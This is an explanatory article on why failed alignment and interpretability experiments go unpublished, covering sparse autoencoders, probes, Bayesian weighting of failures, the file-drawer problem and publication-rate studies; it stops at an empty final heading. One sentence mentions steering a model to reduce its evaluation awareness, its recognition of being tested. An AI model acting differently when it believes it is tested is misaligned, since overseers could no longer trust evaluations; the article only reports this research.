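# Unpublished negative results and failed approaches in AI safety research

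## Negative results and how alignment research is published

Alignment research is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems do what people intend and checking whether they do. Much of it is experimental. Researchers try out ideas for reading a model's internal state or changing its behavior, and these ideas often fail. A negative result is a finding that a method did not work or did not beat a simpler one, or that an expected effect did not appear. Some negative results are published in papers or public posts, but others stay in notebooks, private documents and conversations, where the next person with the same idea may never find them.

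One small failed project from 2025 is on record because the researcher, who keeps his code under the name BorisTheBrave, wrote it up himself in *My failed AI safety research projects Q1 Q2 2025*. While on sabbatical and teaching himself AI safety, he tried to find out how language models memorise facts. Google DeepMind had already put a good deal of effort into the question, and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research there, had told him directly that it was "cursed". He trained a toy model to memorise a table of random true-or-false facts, then studied the circuits that formed inside it. They resembled a way of factoring the table as a matrix, but he could draw nothing conclusive from that. The network seemed to exploit coincidences in the random facts, which would explain why nobody finds a readable meaning in its workings. His firmest finding was that such models store about two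 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the network), which he later learned was already a standard result in machine learning.

His case is mild because he had a warning and was working mainly to learn. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) describes a worse one, in which a researcher discovers months or years into a project that someone elsewhere tried the same approach and abandoned it without publishing. Researchers who repeat a successful project can find the earlier paper and see that they were scooped, but a failed project leaves no paper, so the duplication stays invisible. Lee claims that every researcher has had this experience, but gives no examples or count.

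### Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and baselines

Many alignment techniques work on a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe is a classifier that uses these numbers to detect some property, such as harmful intent in a request. For an activation vector x, it computes a weighted sum, w·x + b, and a high value counts as a detection. Researchers fit the weights w and the offset b on labelled examples, which takes little computing power.

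A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature is a concept people can understand. *Methodological disaster zone*, a text hosted at Stanford, explains how it works. The SAE turns an activation vector x into a longer list h in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per feature. The entries of h determine which features are active and how strongly. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and pushes most of h towards zero.

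Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction v to its activations x while it runs, giving x + αv, where α sets the strength. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to reduce its evaluation awareness, which is its recognition that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes this work as its motivating example.

A baseline is the simpler method against which a researcher compares a new one. For an SAE that detects harmful requests, the natural baseline is a linear probe; for steering, it might be a better prompt or some additional training. The choice of baseline can decide the result. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs kept appearing and then vanished once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. Sometimes the useful comparison is with a model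 that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that high scores on common SAE measures do not by themselves show that an SAE has recovered anything the model learned, and recommends routinely running the same measures on randomised models.

### What counts as a negative result

Earlier work had found that language models add numbers using trigonometry, by representing each number as a position on a helix. In one of the sabbatical projects, BorisTheBrave looked for the same method in multiplication, using logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. He found a direction in the activations that tracked the logarithm of a number. But ablation, which disables a component to see what depends on it, had no significant effect, and he found no sign of the circular part of the helix.

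A method may work well and still fail to beat a baseline. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help detect harmful intent in prompts that differ systematically from the training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the team said worked very well and took little compute.

Josh Engels, an interpretability researcher, reported a failed replication in a reply to a reader. His team had also trained with the original paper's setup, and the method still did not work. He acknowledged that the behaviour they had picked, a taste for risk, might be a bad test, and planned to try other behaviours.

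Some projects end before reaching a conclusion. BorisTheBrave had early access to ITDA, a new kind of SAE that is far easier to train. He improved its reconstruction loss by 10%, but stopped because he could not convince himself that its features were good enough to justify more time and he had several other things to do.

Machine learning has a narrower definition. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper that calls on the field to publish more failures, start from the null hypothesis, the default assumption that researchers try to overturn with an experiment. In empirical machine learning, they write, this is usually that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant subset of problems. A result is positive if the evidence rejects this hypothesis and negative if it does not. Under this definition, the terms do not describe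 a result's quality, though Karl and colleagues think the field treats them as if they did.

Negative results in machine learning can be divided into new methods that fail to beat the best existing ones and existing methods that turn out worse than people expected. The second kind is more respected and published more often. A well-known example is a 1994 paper by Bengio and colleagues on vanishing gradients, the tendency of the training signal in recurrent networks to fade as it passes back through many steps. That failure prompted Hochreiter and Schmidhuber to design the long short-term memory network, published in 1997, to address the weakness directly.

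The definition fits only some alignment work. It fits the SAE comparison at DeepMind, although that work belongs partly to both categories because SAEs were an established tool but unproven on the task the team was trying. The memorisation project does not fit at all, because the researchers were studying how a network does something and had no rival method or performance score. Much interpretability research is like this, so a definition for alignment also has to cover effects that fail to appear.

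There is a second difficulty. "The evidence does not allow rejection" describes a large, careful experiment that found nothing, and equally a hurried one that could not have found anything. Lee's classification is an attempt to separate these:

- Type A, methodological failure: the approach was flawed, for instance because the sample was too small or the researcher ignored a known confounder.
- Type B, substantive null result: a sound experiment came out negative.
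- Type C, ambiguous: nobody can tell whether the effect is absent or the execution was poor.

Lee considers Type B failures almost always informative, but Type A failures worth publishing only when the mistake is common enough that a warning would help others avoid it. Lee acknowledges that the scheme is untested, and two readers might not sort the same failures the same way. The multiplication project looks like Type C. One person adapted existing code, ran some ablations and moved on, so an outsider cannot tell whether a more thorough search would have found the helix.

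A study that Anthropic published on its Alignment Science Blog in 2026 comes much closer to Type B. It tested whether interpretability tools helped a predictor model judge claims about which feature of a prompt drives another model's behaviour, and found that they did not. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor, through sweeps of the settings and manual and automated attempts to use the tools better. The researchers also looked for the reason, and found that the tools' output usually described the feature and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

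If a method works on four of the five models a researcher tries, the result is positive with an exception. If the researcher tries only one model and the method fails, the result is negative for that model and not yet for any other. Karl and colleagues do not settle how many models would make up their "relevant subset". They do consider the objection that a failure in one setting has limited value because poor tuning, an unsuitable test problem or a bug might explain it. They reply that a small published improvement may equally depend on lucky tuning or hand-picked datasets, and that both problems call for careful experiments. This reply addresses sloppy work better than scope, since one success is enough to show that a method can work somewhere, but one failure does not show that it would fail in settings nobody tried.

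A project that ran out of time is harder to classify, and the answer depends on whether someone ran the deciding comparison. In the ITDA project, the researcher doubted the quality of the features but had no test that settled the question, so the project was unfinished and not a negative result. If he had run the comparison, found that his method lost, and then not had a free week to write it up, he would have had an unpublished negative result. Lee similarly distinguishes a well-powered clinical trial that finds no effect from a preliminary computation that never converged, whose failure may reflect only a choice in the implementation.

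### The file drawer and degrees of being unpublished

Unfinished projects and unpublished negative results both end up in what is usually called the file drawer, a name that comes from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal. In *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, Rosenthal (1979) noted that in any research area, no one can tell how many studies have been done but never reported. In the extreme case he described, none of the effects that behavioural scientists study are real. By convention, they accept a result as significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time, so about 5% of their experiments would still pass that test by luck. The journals would be filled with those experiments, while the other 95% sat in file drawers at the laboratory.

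Rosenthal did not claim that matters were this bad, and he cites four authors who had voiced the same suspicion between 1959 and 1967. He added a calculation of how many unpublished null results it would take for a published conclusion to lose its significance. The method needs a number of comparable studies on one question, which alignment research seldom has. Rosenthal's term is more widely used than his calculation, and Lishner (2021), who proposed a typology of unpublished studies, credits him with coining it. The same worry appears in empirical AI safety. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, describes publication bias in other sciences, where researchers write up only the studies that worked, and suggests ways for the field to avoid it.

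Negative results in alignment research can be unpublished to different degrees, which the image of a file drawer doesn't capture. Some attempts are never written up at all. One reader of BorisTheBrave's post objected that its projects hardly counted as failures, because each had a write-up and code, and most failed projects don't get that far. He was more curious about the ones that had ended earlier. Other attempts are recorded where only a few people can see them, such as in a shared document, a team's chat or a restricted code repository. The same reader found that the ITDA code, which the public post linked to, was in a private repository.

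Some failures are reported inside a paper about something else, in an appendix, a footnote or one line of a figure. Karl and colleagues would like more of these reports. They point to a widely read 2018 paper by Redmon and Farhadi that has a section on approaches that failed, though it includes little analysis of why. Failures reported this way are public but hard to find by searching, because the paper's title and abstract don't mention them.

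Informal posts are easier to find if the title announces the failure. Anyone who searches for group SAEs will probably find Engels's post "Negative Results on Group SAEs". He reported his failed replication, however, in a section headed "Investigating Further" and mentioned it again in a reply to a comment. That result is published, but a newcomer about to try the same method could easily miss it.

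### Where alignment research appears

How far a failure gets on this scale depends partly on where the field publishes. Journals play a small part. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how machine learning as a whole has largely left them for preprint servers, which are quicker and reduce the risk of getting scooped. The main one, arXiv, asks for a complete paper in scholarly form. Its moderators check that the paper belongs there, but no referee judges the findings, so the only particular obstacle to posting a negative result is the work of writing it up.

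The large machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, use referees, and their guidelines ask for significance, relevance, novelty and soundness. Karl and colleagues argue that because these are hard to measure, reviewers use performance as a proxy, which puts a method that lost to its baseline at a disadvantage. Competition for reviewers' attention is also growing. Lee, using figures from the detection company Pangram Labs, puts submissions to ICLR at roughly 7,000 in 2024 and nearly 20,000 in 2026.

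Many safety researchers find even preprints slow. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might think, "We can’t be standing around writing." Much of the field's work therefore appears on two linked websites. LessWrong is a discussion site where anyone can open an account and post, subject to moderation. The Alignment Forum is a smaller, curated site for technical work, with restricted membership. Neither requires a set format, a minimum number of experiments or a comparison with earlier literature. Any review happens after publication, through votes and comments. A post can cover a failed project in three paragraphs, as BorisTheBrave's did.

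Only a company's staff and their collaborators can publish on its laboratory blog, and the company decides what goes out. The scientific bar varies. Anthropic's study of interpretability tools had the breadth of a conference paper, but its interpretability researchers also publish progress updates, which are informal posts about small, unfinished or failed work. In one such post, *Update on how we train SAEs*, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues describe an improved training recipe and say they have not tested every decision in it. They add that they worked only on lowering the SAE's loss, without asking how well that loss reflects what they ultimately care about. A referee would probably have sent such a paper back, but other people who train SAEs could use the recipe at once.

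A finding can change as it passes through several of these channels. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels began testing SAE probes during a two-week research sprint in the MATS training programme, and posted their first results on LessWrong under a title that said SAE probing was good for "Absolutely something!" After further work, they replaced the title and added a correction at the top, writing that SAE probes did not consistently beat the baselines and were not a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. The negative version, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, passed peer review at ICML in 2025.

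## What a failed attempt proves

When a method fails, either the method does not work or the attempt was too poor to show that it does. One failure rarely settles which, but it raises the probability that the method does not work. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the increase.

### The weight of one failure

Suppose researchers give an untested steering method a 0.30 chance of working. The team that tests it has a 0.6 chance of doing so competently, with correct code and sensible settings. If the method works, a competent test has a 0.8 chance of succeeding, because the test may be too small or the training run unlucky. An incompetent test always fails. The team's test of a working method therefore succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and fails with probability 0.52. Assume for now that a method that does not work never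 appears to succeed. These numbers are illustrative.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the method works after one failure is

P(works | failure) = (0.30 × 0.52) / (0.30 × 0.52 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.156 / 0.856 ≈ 0.18

The effect of further failures is easier to calculate using odds, the probability that the method works divided by the probability that it does not. The odds start at 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, and each independent failure multiplies them by 0.52. The probability that the method works falls to about 0.10 after two failures and about 0.06 after three.

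The result depends heavily on the team. If a team has a 0.95 probability of executing the method competently, then after one failure the probability that the method works is about 0.09. A single failure by a very reliable team is therefore slightly stronger evidence against the method than two failures by average teams.

| Chance of competent execution | Chance that a working method succeeds | Probability after one failure | After three independent failures |
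|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.006 |

Lee's methodological failures belong near the top of this table and his substantive null results near the bottom. In *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, an essay on bad research habits in machine learning, Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) point out that an idea that failed only because someone implemented it badly, as in the top row, could still be influential once implemented properly.

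How much researchers learn from a failure also depends on how likely they thought the method was to work. If they gave it a 0.50 chance, one failure by the average team lowers that to 0.34. If they gave it only a 0.05 chance, the same failure lowers that to 0.03, and they have learned very little. Karl and colleagues similarly argue that there is seldom much sense in publishing a negative result that everyone could have predicted.

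### Failures that share a cause

Multiplying the odds by 0.52 for every failure is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one team's mistake does not make another team more likely to make the same one. Teams that copy the same code also copy its bugs. If they use the same dataset, they share its labelling errors, and if they all test the same model, they may have picked one in which the effect is absent.

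In the extreme case, three teams run identical code that is sound with probability 0.6. If the method works, all three still fail with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2³, or about 0.405. Their three failures lower the probability that the method works to 0.15, whereas independent failures would have lowered it to 0.06. A hundred more failures with the same code would hardly change the 0.15 figure, because rerunning the code does not reduce the 0.4 chance that it is broken.

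Aliyev and Rustamov (2026), in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, describe a case like this from deepfake detection. They built a detector that adds information about an image's frequencies to an ordinary image network, then compared it with a smaller network without the additions. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake video above a random genuine one. On heavily compressed video, the smaller network scored 0.959. The full detector scored 0.922, a version without one of its training objectives scored 0.919, and a redesigned version scored 0.914. At the time, Aliyev and Rustamov took this to mean that the frequency information did not help the network.

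But all three versions shared a training recipe. When Aliyev and Rustamov audited their own result, they found several faults that put the frequency method at a disadvantage. One was that the detector's main image network had been trained at a twentieth of the plain network's learning rate. They retrained the second version with the plain network's recipe, and it scored 0.9586, level with the baseline. Restoring only the old learning rate lowered the score by about four points out of 100, and the drop reappeared in two further training runs.

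The frequency method still gave no detectable gain, so the result was still negative. But the original conclusion that the additions made detection worse was wrong, even though three failures had seemed to support it.

### What selection does to the record

Methods that do not work sometimes appear to succeed because of a lucky random seed or a weak baseline. Suppose ten teams test a useless method, and each has a one-in-ten chance of a spurious success. On average, one team succeeds and nine fail. If teams publish successes with probability 0.9 and failures with probability 0.2, they publish an average of 0.9 successes and 1.8 failures. A third of the expected publications are successes, although only a tenth of the attempts were. If teams published failures with probability 0.05, two-thirds of the expected publications would be successes.

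*A Generalized Publication Bias Model* (Schonemann and Scargle, 2008) gives the general version of this calculation. It groups studies by the strength of their results, multiplies each group's share of all studies by its chance of publication, and adds the products to get the share of studies that are published. In its example, 60% of studies have weak results and a 0.2 chance of publication, 30% have middling results and a 0.4 chance, and 10% have strong results and a 0.9 chance. About a third of all studies are therefore published, which leaves about two unpublished studies for every published one.

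"Published" has a broad meaning in these models. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, lists fourteen steps from carrying out a study to including its data in a combined analysis, including writing the paper, submitting it and, near the end, someone finding it in a literature search. People make decisions at every step, and the study's result may influence any of them.

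Bayes' rule shows how badly the published record can mislead. A reader who starts with a 0.30 probability that the method works might find one published success and two published failures, roughly what the ten teams would produce. The success multiplies the odds that the method works by 4.8 (0.48/0.10), and each failure multiplies them by 0.58 (0.52/0.90). The reader ends at about 0.41, more confident than before in a useless method. Someone who saw all ten results would end at about 0.015.

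Every published result in this example is genuine, but together they mislead the reader because seven other attempts are missing. The reader could correct most of this error without knowing how those attempts turned out. A team stays silent with probability 0.46 if the method works and 0.73 if it does not, so each team known to have tried and published nothing multiplies the odds that the method works by 0.64. That is nearly as strong as a reported failure. A reader who knew about the seven silent teams, and roughly how often teams publish each kind of result, would put the probability that the method works at about 0.03. A list of who had tried what would therefore be very useful, even without results.

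### The fail-safe number

Researchers rarely know how many attempts are missing. In *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, Rosenthal instead calculates how many hidden studies it would take to overturn a published finding, which is called the fail-safe number.

It starts from each study's Z score, which is the measured effect divided by its standard error. If there is no real effect, chance alone produces a Z of 1.645 or more 5% of the time. To combine k studies, add their Z scores and divide by the square root of k. Now add N hidden studies whose Z scores average zero. The sum stays the same, but the divisor grows to the square root of k + N. Setting the combined score equal to 1.645 and solving for N gives

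N = (sum of Z)² / 2.706 − k

where 2.706 is 1.645 squared. For ten studies with an average Z of 2, the sum is 20 and N is 400/2.706 − 10, or about 138. Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, report Rosenthal's rule of thumb that publication bias is unlikely to be a concern if N is above 5k + 10. Here that threshold is 60, so the finding looks safe.

The fail-safe number wrongly assumes that hidden studies average zero. If there is no real effect and only the highest 5% of scores are published, the remaining scores must average less than zero. Scargle puts their average at −0.11, which adds up over many hidden studies. *Selection Models and the File Drawer Problem* (Iyengar and Greenhouse, 1988) examines the fail-safe number and an alternative to it. Fragkos and colleagues give Iyengar and Greenhouse's corrected formula, which uses the negative average.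 For the ten studies above, the correction lowers the number from 138 to about 59, just under Rosenthal's threshold. Scargle also argues, more crudely, that ten hidden studies would be enough to bring the average to exactly zero if each matched a published study with the sign of its score reversed.

The correction took a long time to get published. According to Schonemann and Scargle, critics of the method, Rosenthal and Donald Rubin reviewed 345 studies in 1978 and calculated a fail-safe number of 65,122. A commentator in the same journal issue gave a counterexample. In 1980 Richard Darlington wrote a fuller critique. He argued that if all 345 studies were chance successes, and 5% of null studies succeed by chance, there would be 20 × 345, or 6,900, studies in total. *Psychological Bulletin*, which had published Rosenthal's paper, rejected the critique in 1981 and a similar one by Hoben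 Thomas in 1988. Iyengar and Greenhouse's paper came out in a different journal that year.

Other objections would remain even if the hidden average were right. Version 5.2 of the handbook from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, advises reviewers not to use the fail-safe number, partly because different ways of calculating it give widely different answers, and partly because it concentrates on statistical significance when readers need to know how large the effect is. Rosenberg (2005), in *The file-drawer problem revisited*, objects that earlier versions of the number give every study equal weight, and proposes a weighted one. Fragkos and colleagues add that hidden studies might also have small positive effects, in which case the true number would be higher.

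The main alternative is a selection model, which assumes a link between a study's result and its chance of publication, then uses that link to estimate the effect and the bias together. Iyengar and Greenhouse preferred this approach. But the assumed link is a guess, and the estimate can depend heavily on it. *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (2016) therefore recommends running such models under a range of assumptions to see how much the estimate changes, and relying less on any single corrected figure.

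None of this carries over well to machine-learning benchmarks. Calculating the fail-safe number requires a Z score from each study, but many machine-learning papers report one score per method with no standard error. Gencoglu and colleagues cite work in which changing only the random seed produced statistically significant differences between runs of leading methods. Karl and colleagues cite an analysis of Kaggle competitions, where teams compete for the best score on a shared problem. In that analysis, several winning margins were smaller than the noise in the evaluation.

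The formula also applies only to independent tests of one hypothesis. Benchmark papers usually don't meet this condition, because each proposes a different method and they share test data. Researchers who keep adjusting their methods to the same test set gradually fit its quirks. Gencoglu and colleagues describe how other researchers built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small images, and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 15%.

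Hidden attempts in machine learning are also unlikely to average zero effect, since many will have performed worse than the baseline. A figure of 138 hidden attempts is reassuring only when each attempt is a separate study with its own participants. A researcher who tries several settings on several seeds can run that many in one project and report the best result.

### What makes a negative result informative

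By Bayes' rule, a negative result is stronger evidence against a method the more likely the attempt was to succeed if the method worked. Readers have to judge that likelihood from the write-up.

The first thing to check is whether the new method was tuned at least as much as the baseline. Aliyev and Rustamov's first comparison failed this check because they trained the two networks with different recipes, and the frequency detector's recipe hurt its performance. Even their corrected test used settings taken from the baseline. They didn't search for the best settings for the frequency detector, and they list this as a limitation.

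A strong baseline can rule out other explanations for a failure. In Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), linear probes detected harmful intent well, so a lack of usable signal in the activations cannot explain why the SAEs did worse. Researchers still dispute how broadly that result applies.

A positive control runs the same procedure on a case where it should succeed. For the search for a helix in multiplication, the natural control is addition, where earlier work had already found a helix. If the code cannot find the helix in addition, its failure to find one in multiplication is weak evidence that none exists. If a competent team passes the control nine times in ten and an incompetent team once in ten, a pass raises the probability that the team is competent from 0.60 to 0.93. A failed attempt at the new method then lowers the probability that the method works from 0.30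 to about 0.10, compared with 0.18 without the control.

Aliyev and Rustamov had something close to a control. When they scored the frequency part of one version of their detector on its own, it reached an AUC of 0.85 on heavily compressed video, so compression had not destroyed the signal. They still could not tell whether the plain network already had the same information or their way of combining the two parts wasted it.

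The write-up should also state which models and data it covers and the smallest effect the experiment could have detected. Aliyev and Rustamov estimate that their design had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 1.5 to 1.7 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of half a point. They limit their conclusion to one family of older deepfakes compressed once in one format, and say that they did not test fakes made with diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator.

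Karl and colleagues think releasing code matters even more for negative results than for positive ones, because a surprising failure might just be a bug and others need to be able to check. Code also lets readers see whether two failures are independent. If two teams report that the same method failed, but their repositories share a training script, the second report adds much less evidence that the method doesn't work.

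Few write-ups will meet all of these standards, but a failure by an unknown team can still be useful evidence. A sceptic could reasonably give little weight to one failure by a team that is probably incompetent, which only moves the probability from 0.30 to 0.26 in the table above. But ten independent failures by teams that weak would lower it to 0.07, so even poor evidence is worth collecting if there is enough of it. Now suppose a reader thinks an unknown team is equally likely to be very good, with a 0.95 chance of competent execution, or poor, with a 0.25 chance. The average is 0.6, so the team's failure counts exactly as much as the one in the first example.

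The objection is much stronger when the method is well established. If people are 90% sure that a method works and an average team fails to get it working, the probability that it works only falls to 82%, while the probability that the team ran the test competently falls from 60% to 30%. Most readers would blame the team, and they would usually be right. For a new method with a 30% chance of working, the same failure lowers the probability that the team was competent only from 60% to 53%, and is mainly evidence against the method.

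## How many failed attempts go unpublished

To correct for teams that don't publish their failures, a reader has to know what share of failures is published. Measuring that share requires a list of every study started, which few fields keep. Readers can't work it out from published papers alone. If 90% of a field's papers report success, researchers may be publishing everything, or half of their ideas may fail and they may be publishing every success but only one failure in nine.

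Lee cites Daniele Fanelli's analysis of over 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007. The share with positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. That looks suspiciously high, but it doesn't show how many results went unpublished. To find out, researchers have either tracked down a complete list of studies or compared ordinary papers with papers that journals accepted before the results existed.

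### A complete list of survey experiments

One such list comes from TESS (Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences), a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments for researchers on representative samples of American adults. Academics review each proposal, and in the early 2010s TESS accepted about 23% of them. It also requires a sample large enough to detect the expected effect, so a null result is seldom due only to having too few participants. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) used TESS's archive of the studies it has run to find out what became of them.

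They took all 249 studies from 2002 to 2012, searched for the resulting papers, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. They dropped seven studies published as book chapters and 21 whose results or publication status they could not determine, which left 221. Using the researchers' own accounts, they classified results as strong if the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if the tests supported few or none, and mixed otherwise.

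| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |

About two-thirds of the null results were never written up. Researchers published 10 of the 17 null results they did write up (59%) and 56 of the 87 strong ones (64%), and Franco and colleagues found no significant link between result and publication at this stage. Seventeen papers are too few to rule out a moderate bias among editors, but studies of medical registries and conference abstracts, which Franco and colleagues cite, also found little or no such bias.

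Two researchers whose TESS experiments failed later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit. In both cases the TESS experiment, which was the better study, is missing from the literature.

The 65% figure is fairly robust. The excluded studies include six that their authors never wrote up and whose results are unknown. If all six had null results, the figure would be 69%.

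These rates also change the earlier calculation about silent teams, which assumed that teams publish successes with probability 0.9 and failures with probability 0.2. TESS authors published null results at almost exactly the assumed rate of 0.2, but they published strong results at a rate of only 0.62. Silence is weaker evidence of failure when many successes also go unpublished. Each silent team now multiplies the odds that the method works by 0.79 instead of 0.64, so a reader who learns of seven silent teams ends with a probability of about 0.12 that it works, instead of 0.03.

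Publication rates differ between fields. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48% of negative ones. The rate for negative trials is more than twice that for null survey experiments.

### Registered reports as a comparison

A journal accepts a registered report on the strength of its plan, so the result doesn't affect whether the paper is published. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 registered reports that psychology journals had published by November 2018 with 152 standard papers, drawn at random from those containing a phrase such as "test the hypothesis". The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

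This 52-point gap does not measure how many negative results go unpublished, because researchers choose which projects to submit as registered reports and may choose hypotheses they doubt. Some of the 71 were direct replications, which people often run because they suspect the original finding was wrong. The preprint of *An excess of positive results* gives the figure without replications as 50%, so replications explain about six points of the gap. The remaining registered reports could also have tested riskier ideas than the standard papers, and the preprint says the comparison did not directly test whether the format reduces bias.

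The TESS figures give a rough idea of how much of the gap unpublished studies could explain. Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive, so the mixed TESS results belong with the strong ones. Authors published 55% of the strong and mixed results combined, and 21% of the null results. If half of all hypotheses in psychology held up, as in the registered reports once replications are excluded, and authors published at the TESS rates, 73% of published papers would be positive. That accounts for 23 of the 46 points between 50% and 96%. Accounting for all 46 would require positive results to be 24 times as likely to be published as negative ones.

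Something else must explain the rest. Researchers may pick riskier hypotheses for registered reports, or they may adjust their analyses and hypotheses in standard papers until something comes out positive. The calculation cannot separate these explanations, and its publication rates come from a set of studies in which political science was the largest field.

Ordinary preregistration provides a check on the second explanation. Researchers record their plan in advance, but they can still shelve the study, and journals still decide whether to publish it after seeing the results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The proportion of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others, so fixing the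 plan in advance made no visible difference under these conditions.

The size of the gap depends heavily on what researchers count, which weakens the case that the decision to publish matters more than adjusted analyses. Van den Akker and colleagues included nearly every statistical result in the standard papers, while Scheel and colleagues took only the first hypothesis, which is usually the one the paper depends on. This is probably one reason why standard papers scored 68% in the first study and 96% in the second. Two further comparisons, which mixed registered reports with ordinary preregistered studies, found 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%.

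O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, paired each of 170 registered reports with two standard papers matched by subject, and still found that fewer of the registered reports' hypotheses were supported.

Parapsychology is an unusually clean test case because, if telepathy and similar phenomena do not exist, all its hypotheses are false and the choice of hypothesis should hardly affect the results. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 parapsychology papers, found that 8.4% of 131 tests in registered reports were statistically significant, compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in the other papers. Chance alone would produce about 5%, which is within the margin of error of the rate for registered reports but far below the rate for the other papers. Differences in topic did not explain the gap. So unpublished failures and flexible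 analysis can produce a large gap by themselves, although this does not show how much of the gap in mainstream psychology they produce.

### Machine learning and weak baselines

Machine learning has nothing like the TESS archive. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, point out that AI conferences and journals do not require preregistration, which would at least leave a record of what researchers planned. They also write that AI researchers rarely publish negative results, but give no rate.

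Good numbers exist for one narrow area, the use of neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow. Standard numerical methods already solve these equations, so the networks are mainly useful if they are faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for every article up to April 2023 that compared the two on speed or computation required, and found 82. Of these, 76 (93%) claimed that machine learning did better, four claimed that it did worse, and two reported similar or varied performance.

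McGreivy and Hakim then checked the baselines behind the 76 claims. Standard solvers can run faster at lower accuracy, so a fair test has to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. It also has to use a standard method that is efficient for the problem. Sixty of the 76 articles broke at least one of these rules (79% of the claims of success and 73% of all the articles), two were doubtful, and 14 passed.

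They also reran ten of the comparisons, mainly from highly cited articles, with stronger baselines. In seven, the standard method did better. One method reported as 24 times faster than the standard one was ten times slower than the stronger baseline. The ten were not a random sample, so they don't show that 70% of the claims are false. But some negative results in this area have been published as positive ones, and a search for unpublished work would miss them.

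To look for unreported results, McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks. These networks learn to satisfy the equation directly, and specialists know that they solve it much more slowly than standard solvers do. Only five of the 60 abstracts mentioned speed relative to standard solvers, compared with 61 of the 76 in the first group. McGreivy and Hakim conclude that authors almost always highlight favourable comparisons and rarely report unfavourable ones.

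Part of this contrast comes from how they chose the articles. The first group includes only articles that compared speeds, while the second group did not have to. Only seven of the 60 articles in the second group compared speeds at all, and five of those seven mentioned the comparison in the abstract, which is close to the proportion in the first group. The lack of a comparison in the other 53 is still suspicious, but there is no count of how many articles on other methods also lacked one. Lee presents the review as showing that researchers almost never publish when machine learning fails to outperform other methods, but McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of this, not proof.

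### What researchers report about themselves

Springer Nature, a large scientific publisher, surveyed researchers about their null results. Of the 11,069 who responded, 85% said that sharing null results is important. *The benefits of sharing null results*, one part of the survey report, warns that people who already cared about the topic may have been more likely to take part.

*Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* reports that about 19% of survey respondents (2,119) had sent a journal a paper based wholly or mostly on null results. A further 13% (1,489) had obtained null results and thought it important to share them, but had never tried. We can't calculate a sharing rate from these figures because some respondents had no null results and others shared theirs outside journals. Among respondents who had null results and knew of some support for sharing them, such as a policy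 or funding, 72% had shared them or tried to, and 34% had submitted them to a journal. Respondents who knew of no support were less likely to have shared their null results or tried to, so the rate for everyone with null results must be below 72%.

Even an overall rate would not be comparable with the TESS figures, because the survey counts people, while Franco and colleagues counted studies. A researcher who posts one of ten null results counts in the survey as having shared null results, even though the other nine are still hidden.

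The acceptance figures are easier to compare. Of the 2,119 respondents who had submitted a null paper, 58% said a journal had accepted their most recent one, almost the same as the 59% in TESS. The samples are so different that the similarity may be a coincidence. The survey did not ask how many journals people had tried first, and researchers who expected a rejection may never have submitted.

### What exists for alignment research

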